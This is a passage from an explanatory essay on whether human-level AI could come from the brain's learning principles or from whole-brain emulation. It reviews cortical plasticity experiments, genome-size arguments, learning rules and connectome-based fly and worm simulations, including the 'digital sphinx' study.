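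Some whales have a much larger cortex than humans but nothing like human language. Bostrom suggested that a simple difference might explain this, such as an inborn drive in humans to learn about abstract relationships, which would be of little use to a whale.

*Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a lecture from the MIT-based research centre CBMM, traces a strong version of the uniformity idea to the neuroscientist Otto Creutzfeldt. On this view, the cortex is the same filter everywhere, and what each area does depends on what it connects to. The cortex does start out fairly uniform, as a layered sheet with common features throughout, according to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*. Genes then mark out regions, partly through opposing chemical gradients, and neural activity helps to form the finer structures within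 them.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate relay stations deep in the brain. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported redirecting the signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, surgeons damaged one of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

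In the grown ferrets, neurons in the auditory cortex responded to light. Normal auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies, but *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that these animals had a two-dimensional map of what they saw. The map depended partly on the new signals and partly on wiring typical of the auditory pathway. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the neurons had also formed groups that preferred edges at particular angles, as in the visual cortex, but the groups were arranged in a less orderly way.

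Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether a rewired ferret experienced light as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how they rewired only one side of the brain, and trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light shown to the normal side. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They could still do this after losing the normal visual relay on that side, but not after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

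In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but not their usual interpretation. The ferrets only had to notice a light, so the test did not show that they used the new groups of edge-detecting neurons. The auditory and visual areas also had similar circuits to begin with, and nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is organised differently. Makin and Krakauer think that the auditory cortex applied a general operation to a new input, as Sur's group had suggested.

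This is a serious objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can become anything, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. If the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations whatever the input, an engineer has fewer operations to discover. The ferret experiments cannot show whether areas that handle planning or language use the same operations.

Bostrom's other animal example has a similar limit. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. The transplants developed barrels, clusters of neurons that each correspond to one whisker. The experiment showed that the right structure formed, but not that the rats could feel with it, so it does not establish Bostrom's conclusion that visual cortex can take over the functions of the touch area.

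### Braille readers and damaged brains

Bostrom's human example was a 1997 study by Leonardo Cohen and colleagues. They asked people who had been blind since early life to identify Braille letters by touch while magnetic pulses briefly disrupted different parts of the cortex. Pulses over the visual cortex led to twice as many errors as pulses delivered into the air. Sighted people who felt raised letters made no more errors than usual when the pulses were over their visual cortex.

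Makin and Krakauer point out that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. A later study found that pulses over the visual cortex also interfered with understanding words, so the original errors may have been unrelated to feeling the dots. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other parts of the brain.

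This use of the visual cortex does not require blindness. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that after sighted adults were taught Braille, reading by touch came to activate their visual cortex, including an area that normally responds to printed words. Magnetic pulses over that area made their Braille reading less accurate. Makin and Krakauer take such results as evidence that the area could already process touch, and that practice or blindness strengthens this ability.

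Experiments with deaf cats support them. Cooling a patch of cortex temporarily switches it off. When researchers cooled an auditory area that hearing cats use to locate sounds, deaf cats lost almost all ability to locate things they saw on the side opposite the cooled area. The area apparently still located things, but by sight instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, which had become visual cortex in the rewired ferrets, had no effect on the deaf cats' vision.

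Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, doubt that this explains everything. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder arithmetic, and those with stronger responses do better on tests of grammar. Strengthening a few existing inputs does not seem enough to turn a visual area into one that processes grammar. But Xiao and colleagues also report that in people born without eyes, the connections between visual areas are still arranged like a map of the visual field. Genes therefore seem to fix much of the layout, while experience has more influence over what some areas do.

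Bostrom's claim about early brain damage needs the most correction. Most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, so other areas often do not take over. Language is a partial exception, because some children who lose the usual language areas on the left learn to speak normally with the matching areas on the right. But the right side already takes some part in language in most people, and damage to it can also delay a child's speech, so the spare capacity was mostly in an area similar to the lost one.

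### How much the genome can specify

The size of the human genome provides a more general argument for simple principles. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the destination of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genes must therefore supply general rules for growing connections, while chance and experience determine the details.

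In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome without its repetitions takes up 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 he had raised his estimate to 50 million bytes. He attributed about half of that to the brain, and equated that half with a million lines of code.

The biologist PZ Myers replied angrily in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is only the data, and the program is the development of the whole organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. On Kurzweil's figures it would take about 12 bytes of code, but biologists had to experiment on the proteins it affects to learn what it does. Myers added that nobody could yet predict from a protein's sequence how it folds. By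 the end of 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could do this for most proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know what it does in a growing brain.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed working out the brain's design from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both men agreed this would not work. They still disagreed about whether a small genome means a simple brain. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and concludes that all the software it runs must be simple.

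The comparison with a processor is less damaging than it looks. A processor's software comes from outside, but an adult brain also gets much of its content from outside, through learning. Bostrom's machine would learn this content the same way, so nobody would have to write it.

Myers's point about development is stronger. A gene does not have to describe how its protein folds or what the protein sticks to, because physics determines both. Programmers who want to avoid simulating this chemistry must write down its results instead, and nobody knows how much code that would take, so Kurzweil's million lines are not a real estimate of the work. A short program can also be very hard to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, far too long to find by searching through every program.

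The genome is too small to specify an enormous arbitrary table of inborn connections, which rules out the most extreme form of Bostrom's worst case. Inborn structure may still be important. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most of what animals do is innate. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal can stand within hours of birth. In his view, animals learn quickly because they have evolved circuits that are ready to learn the right things.

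Zador called the limit on what genes can carry the "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room to list every connection. The human genome doesn't have room to do this for the human brain, so compact wiring rules had to evolve, and Zador thought such rules might generalise better than arbitrary circuits. In 2024 he, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks, using a small "genome" to generate the connection strengths of a much larger network. Some of the larger networks performed almost as well before any training as fully trained ones, although their genomes were several orders of magnitude smaller than the networks themselves.

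So people who expect a simple learner and people who expect rich innate structure can both cite the same arithmetic. Even 1 per cent of the human genome is 7.5 megabytes, hundreds of times the size of the few hundred lines of code that define Llama's architecture. That leaves room for a great deal of useful detail that nobody has put into a program.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves thought that understanding this detail would take far longer than Kurzweil expected. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their 2011 article, in which they argued that software for human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They considered such an understanding unlikely by 2045 unless science sped up enormously.

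They expected it to slow down instead. In the passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that the study of natural systems demands more and more specialised knowledge as it advances. They say that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds, in which someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would still not know enough to simulate its flight.

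Christof Koch, the chief scientist of Allen's brain institute, raised a similar worry in a 2012 article, which Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* discusses. One side of a synapse contains about a thousand kinds of protein, and Koch estimated that fully analysing their possible interactions would take about 2,000 years. But biologists can skip most of these combinations if the proteins work in fairly separate groups.

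Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must reuse the same designs. Myers quotes his example of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, where a module with four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times. Kurzweil also compared the brain to the pancreas. To build an artificial pancreas, engineers have to understand what the insulin-producing cells do, but they don't have to model every part of every cell.

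The arithmetic supports Kurzweil against the claim that evolution refined every circuit separately. Myers objects that repeated neurons are still "as unique as a snowflake", but this matters less for a machine that will learn its own differences than for copying a particular brain. Still, the brain is not one module repeated throughout, and in Edge's *One Half an Argument* Kurzweil himself had described it as hundreds of regions with different neurons, signals and patterns of connection. He was encouraged by Lloyd Watts, whose software modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and could pick out one speaker against background noise. But the early stages of auditory processing are among the best understood in the brain, so Watts's success is weak evidence of how soon other regions will be modelled.

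Allen and Greaves's bird example can also support the other side, because engineers built aircraft without a complete account of bird flight once they had found enough of the principles of lift and control. Building from scratch was one of the three routes to AI that Allen and Greaves listed, and by 2026 trained networks had got much further by that route than neuroscience had by explaining the brain. The complexity brake is more convincing as a forecast of slow progress in understanding the brain than as a forecast about AI.

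### A test on a machine that people understand

Neuroscientists often hope that more data will let them explain the brain. The microprocessor experiment that Carlsmith cited tested this hope. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of a chip from an Atari games console as if it were an animal. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

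First they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered only to some of the games. A researcher could wrongly conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, when they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needed during start-up and another didn't.

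Other methods gave similarly misleading results. A few transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it. The average activity of each region had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording tested whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, they found some real connections but missed an obvious one when the chip was running Pitfall. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of these methods revealed the chip's basic cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it and carrying it out.

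The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, no random noise and a complete wiring diagram. The diagram was good enough for a perfect simulation, but the simulation still did not explain how the chip computes. However, a chip differs greatly from a brain, and the three games were poor experiments. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought that somebody who guessed the right structure could test the guess fairly easily. Nanda and colleagues did roughly this when they worked out how a small trained network does modular addition, the kind used on a clock.

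The study suggests that recording more neurons may not be enough for the bottom-up route. It bears less directly on learning rules, because the chip never learns and that route does not require anyone to explain what an adult brain is computing.

### How much one neuron does

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large a network must be to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed random signals to the model's synapses and trained networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well.

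This was mainly because of NMDA receptors, which make a branch of the neuron respond much more strongly to several signals together than to the same signals one by one. A neuron therefore does much more than add up its inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

But the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on its components. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial unit with several memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same model neuron with fewer than ten thousand parameters, whereas the earlier networks had used millions. The earlier networks apparently needed many of those parameters to reproduce the neuron's memory of recent signals, because their components had no memory. This weakens the case for the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, which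 assume a deep network for every neuron.

An engineer can replace one complicated neuron with many simple ones. This requires more computing power but no new insight, unless the neuron's branches also affect how it learns.

### Which learning rules the brain uses

The learning rule a synapse follows seems to depend on where it is on the neuron. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in mice that were learning to press a lever. Synapses on a neuron's upper branches tended to grow stronger if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the lower branches tended to grow stronger if they were active when the whole neuron fired. Both rules operated in the same cell, and only the second closely resembles Hebb's.

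Other parts of the brain follow different rules. In the hippocampus, Jeffrey Magee's group found that one strong burst of activity in a neuron can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds before or after it. A mouse's neuron can therefore come to represent a place after a single visit. Hebb's rule can't explain this, because it requires the neurons on both sides of a synapse to be active at almost the same time.

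AI has helped neuroscience most in the study of learning from reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when a reward is better than the animal expected, and less when it is worse. This matches the error signal in a learning method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed for computers. But in 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that some dopamine neurons in mice instead signal how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value, a signal that may help form habits.

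Bostrom's estimate of two or three learning rules now looks too low, and his guess that the basic principles might be worked out in about fifteen years was too optimistic. The list of rules still seems short compared with the number of things people can learn, which was the important part of his claim. But rules for single synapses do not by themselves explain how billions of changes combine to improve behaviour.

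Backpropagation solves this problem for artificial networks. It calculates how a parameter should change using the strengths of the connections between that parameter and the output. In the network with two parameters, for example, the slope for *a* depends on the value of *b*. In the brain, information about the strengths of later synapses has no obvious way to reach an earlier one, and neurons mostly send signals in one direction. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

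Theorists have since found ways around some of the obstacles to backpropagation in the brain. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections rather than copies of the forward connections. The networks still learned, because their forward connections gradually adapted to make the random feedback useful. Two years later Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and similar methods performed much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested that feedback connections in the cortex might nudge each neuron's activity towards a better value, with the size of the nudge serving as the neuron's error signal. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed that the brain first settles into the activity it should have had, then changes its synapses to match. In their simulations this often disturbed old memories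 less than backpropagation did.

Experiments have begun to test whether different neurons receive different error signals, as these theories all require. Valerio Francioni and colleagues let mice earn rewards by controlling the activity of a few of their own neurons. The researchers chose some of these neurons to raise the control signal and others to lower it. As the mice learned, activity in a neuron's upper branches came to depend on which group the neuron belonged to. A single dopamine signal that reached every neuron equally could not produce this difference. The finding is consistent with backpropagation and several rival theories, but it does not show that errors pass backwards through many stages of the brain.

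### What AI took from neuroscience

If working AI had copied the brain closely, its success would be strong evidence for Bostrom's route. The table gives the origins of some of AI's main methods. The transformer, in the last row, is the design behind current language models. Its attention mechanism selects which earlier words matter for predicting the next one.

| Method | Main origin |
|---|---|
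| Networks of simple units | Neuroscience, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts simplified in 1943 |
| Convolutional networks for images | David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats, which inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's network of 1980 |
| Learning from errors in predicted reward | Psychologists' studies of animal learning |
| Backpropagation | Calculus and control engineering |
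| Predicting the next token | Statistical studies of language, including Shannon's |
| Attention in transformers | Work on machine translation |

The general form of AI therefore comes from the brain, and in vision much more does. The training method that made large networks work came from elsewhere, as did the design and the task of language models. Nobody has had a full set of the brain's rules to try in a computer, so this doesn't show that they would fail there. They might even work better in some respects, because people need far less data than networks do and can keep learning as they work.

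### A simple learner with complicated drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the safety of brain-like AI, has given the most developed recent version of Bostrom's view. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) he divides the brain into two parts. About 96 per cent of it by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts life with no useful knowledge of the world and has to learn it all. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains inborn circuits that produce hunger, pain, curiosity and social feelings. These circuits set the goals for the learning part.

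Byrnes thinks that the cortex uses one fairly simple learning algorithm, although genes set its large-scale wiring and adjust the algorithm differently in each region. The inborn drives are more complicated, because evolution had to produce them one by one. A drive to care about other people, for example, must somehow connect a fixed circuit to ideas the cortex has not learned yet. Newborn babies turn towards patterns that look like faces, which suggests one way such a drive could start.

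This division fits the genome argument and the rewired ferrets well. The deaf cats are harder to explain, because an area that locates things whether it receives sights or sounds seems to have had its function set in advance. Byrnes can attribute this to genetically set wiring, but the more useful that wiring is, the less the cortex is learning from scratch, and the longer the description an engineer would need.

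Some of the complicated part may also be optional. Byrnes expects that a machine without human social instincts could be extremely capable, though it would also lack human kindness. It would still need some drives, because a learner that never takes an interest in abstract ideas may not discover them, which was Bostrom's explanation for the whales. In 2025 Byrnes argued that language models do not use the brain's algorithm and that researchers have not yet found it. His belief that the algorithm is simple rests on indirect evidence, because nobody has written it down and shown that it learns as a child does.

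## Simulations built from the wiring of real nervous systems

Bostrom's other route is to copy an adult brain, including everything it has learned, so nobody would have to design a learner or educate it. By 2026 researchers had mapped the wiring of a worm and several fruit flies, turned the maps into programs, and compared those programs with living animals. These experiments are the best test so far of Bostrom's claim that copying a brain requires no insight into how it thinks.

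### From a brain to a program

Neuroscientists call a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them a connectome. Whole brain emulation would turn such a map into a working computer model of the brain. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe the work, it has roughly six steps:

1. Record. While the animal is alive, researchers measure the activity of as many neurons as they can, often with a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They may also switch single neurons on with light to see which others respond.
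2. Scan. After the animal's death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
3. Reconstruct. Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Choose a neuron model. The simplest kind treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. More detailed kinds divide it into compartments and track the channels in its membrane.
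5. Fit. Researchers adjust whatever the pictures do not show, such as the strength of each synapse, until the model's activity matches the recordings.
6. Embody. They connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its output changes what it senses next, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Bostrom's sketch had no recording and no fitting, because he assumed that scientists would already know how each type of neuron behaves.

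Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs by whatever means, from an emulation, which does so by going through the same internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

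Either kind of program would solve the software problem if it performed well enough. But the builders of an emulation would have a reason to expect it to perform well even on tasks they had never tested, since the original brain can do them.

### Costs, coverage and computing needs

Researchers have got much further with mapping brains than with recording their activity, as the table shows. Most of the figures for wiring and recording come from Zanichelli and colleagues (September 2025).

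| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain | A million, about 1 per cent |
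| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients |

Mapping has become far cheaper, mainly because microscopes are faster and AI now does most of the tracing. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. At a resolution of ten nanometres, images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage, and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much.

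Recording a brain's activity has harder limits than scanning its structure, because scientists can scan a dead brain as slowly as they like but have to record a living one while it works. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The methods that cover the most neurons usually take between one and thirty pictures a second, which is too few to catch individual signals. The recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still.

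The computing needs look modest by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes, depending on whether the model treats it as a point or as five compartments. A whole mouse brain then needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one or two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, an Nvidia AI chip, can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split among at least four to seven chips. On the same assumptions, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory and between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a speed that the largest supercomputers nominally exceed.

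Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers mainly lack data. They rarely have a wiring map and recordings from the same animal, and the maps usually lack the molecular details that would show how strong each connection is or how excitable each neuron is. Recordings alone do not supply this information, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To choose between those settings, researchers have to intervene in the living brain and see what changes.

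### The worm

*C. elegans* has so few neurons that it should be the easiest animal to simulate. In 1986, a team led by John White and Sydney Brenner published its connectome, which they had pieced together from images of several worms over about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, no program reproduces all of a worm's behaviour.

The volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the worm C. elegans since 2011. Its model crawls, but when its developers described it in 2018, signals went only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals in both directions. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and makes a simulated body zigzag towards a chemical. Its builders set the properties of the synapses by automatically searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, rather than reading them off the wiring map.

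Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring map predicts where signals go. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the pairs in the head, and were confident of a response in 6 per cent of the pairs they covered. Many pairs that the map joins directly showed no response.

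A missing direct response does not by itself contradict the map, because signals also travel along indirect paths, whose effects may cancel out. To account for this, the researchers modelled the whole network, using synapse counts from the map and standard assumptions about timing, and activated the same neurons in the model. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, the model predicted the strength of the responses less accurately than guessing the average every time. It still agreed poorly with the measurements when the researchers set the strength and sign of every connection to fit them as well as possible.

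One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. Some of these signals arrive in under a second. Mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release matched the map better, though still not well.

The worm may be harder to copy than its size suggests. It relies heavily on such chemicals, and most of its neurons send graded signals instead of the sharp spikes usual in larger animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40 or 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex, so some of the mismatch may arise because the mapped worms were not the recorded ones.

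Another approach is to train a network to predict recordings of neural activity without using the wiring. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on data from 284 worms, and these could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, at 0.7 seconds per step. If the error keeps falling with more data as it did in their experiments, predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

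### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The wiring has predicted much more in the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of a fly's brain into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties, although real ones differ. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if its voltage reaches −45. Otherwise, its voltage drifts back towards rest within a few hundredths of a second. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each of its target neurons in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which transmitter chemical the neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images.

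The researchers took almost all the settings from earlier work and chose only one themselves, the strength of a single synapse's effect on the receiving neuron. At the value they chose, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so most neurons fire only when several inputs coincide.

Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened every time with the real wiring, but in only one of a hundred versions with shuffled connection strengths. The result is not fully independent evidence for the model, because the researchers had set its only free parameter to produce this effect.

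A better test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would lift the proboscis, and in live flies 10 of the 11 did. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those caused some. Overall, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because predicting no movement every time would have scored 87 per cent. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive, since 11 types picked at random would probably have included only one or two that caused movement.

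The model's wrong predictions have plausible causes. A cell type called Phantom lifts the proboscis in real flies, perhaps by silencing another neuron that normally prevents the movement. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until activated, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in the fly but not in the model. When the researchers blocked the production of neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been switched off, so Usnea probably acts through these chemicals, which the model leaves out.

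Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, set the unknown properties by training their model, which covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took from the connectome which neurons connect and by how many synapses. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They fed the model film clips and used backpropagation to adjust those numbers until a small additional network could estimate the motion in the clips from the model's activity.

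They used no recordings of neurons in this training, so they could check the result against 26 earlier studies of real flies. They made fifty versions and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and identified the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still got the preference for light or darkness mostly right, but it did poorly on direction. Training did not compensate for a crude wiring map. Because the method needs training as well as accurate wiring, it depends on people knowing what the circuit is for. That is easy enough for motion detectors, but nobody can write down the task of most regions of a human brain, so the method gives no obvious way to fit a copy of a whole brain.

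### Fly brains with fly bodies

Until recently, fly connectomes mostly covered either the brain or the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Rachel Wilson compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". In June 2026, Wilson and colleagues published a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord together. On 3 September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the equivalent map of a male, made with the Janelia research campus, and described it as the largest brain map to date.

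With the cord included, programmers could connect the whole path from the senses to the muscles, and within days many videos appeared online of fly brains that seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how people had made them and found that most did not show a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it hardly used what it saw. Other programmers had attached a flexible trained controller to the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation, so the original wiring hardly mattered.

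Professional work can have the same problem. Early in 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed a video of it moving through a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had combined a published model of a fly's body with a brain connectome and part of the visual system, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the combination move like a walking fly. Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual-system model, said that any random network connected in this way might walk too. Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

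Realistic movement does not require a connectome. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* describes a simulated fly body with 67 rigid parts that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network that learned by imitating real flies.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the wiring of the fruit fly's brain as the layout of a network and trained the network with rewards to move a simulated fly. It learned from less practice than networks with other layouts, so the wiring seems to be a useful inductive bias, but the skill still came from training.

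### The digital sphinx

The neuroscientist Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington built a virtual fly with the wrong brain, which showed how little such demonstrations prove. They called it a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with parts from different animals. Brunton had reviewed several grant applications for virtual flies and knew many groups had the same idea. The team started in December 2025, hurried to finish a preprint after Eon's announcement, and published the study in *eLife* in August 2026.

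The sphinx worked in a loop:

1. A simulated fly body sent sensory signals to a simulation of the worm's connectome.
2. Activity spread through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons, which in a real worm would bend the body.
3. A separate artificial network converted the activity of those motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted this network so that the body moved more like a real fly.

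After training, the body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for coordinating six of them, and the skill must have come from the training. The worm's neurons only had to supply activity varied enough for the trained network to turn into steps. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for this.

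The experiment shows that lifelike behaviour is not evidence of a faithful copy if a trained stage stands between the copied brain and the body. The wiring may still contribute to behaviour in other models. To test this, researchers can use the control Cowley recommended, which is to scramble the wiring, retrain the same stage and see whether the behaviour gets worse. They can also compare activity inside the model with recordings from live animals.

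*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"; 许, 2026) describes a machine-learning model from a group at Janelia, which Mason McGill presented in November. The model connects the fly's nerve cord to each of the 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted it to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the cord were active in patterns like those of live flies making similar movements. Activating the same neurons while the model walked forwards made it turn.

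### A fly with nothing trained

Another way to avoid the sphinx's problem is to train nothing. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female map, kept the settings of Shiu's model unchanged, and connected the network to a simulated body. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the 32 odour sources. It reached 18 per cent when the researchers rewired the network, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing its partners. It reached 2 per cent when they disconnected the senses and replayed the original fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction.

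This is good evidence that the real wiring mattered, but it contributed less than one might infer from the 95 per cent figure. The body model supplied the pattern of steps, and the researchers wrote the rule for steering. The rule multiplies the difference in odour between the fly's left and right by a number from the network. This number is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, all outputs of the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. Flies without a mushroom body could not find the odours, but when the researchers fixed the number at a suitable value, those flies found every source in a simpler arena. So the wiring's contribution to finding odours was mainly a signal to approach them.

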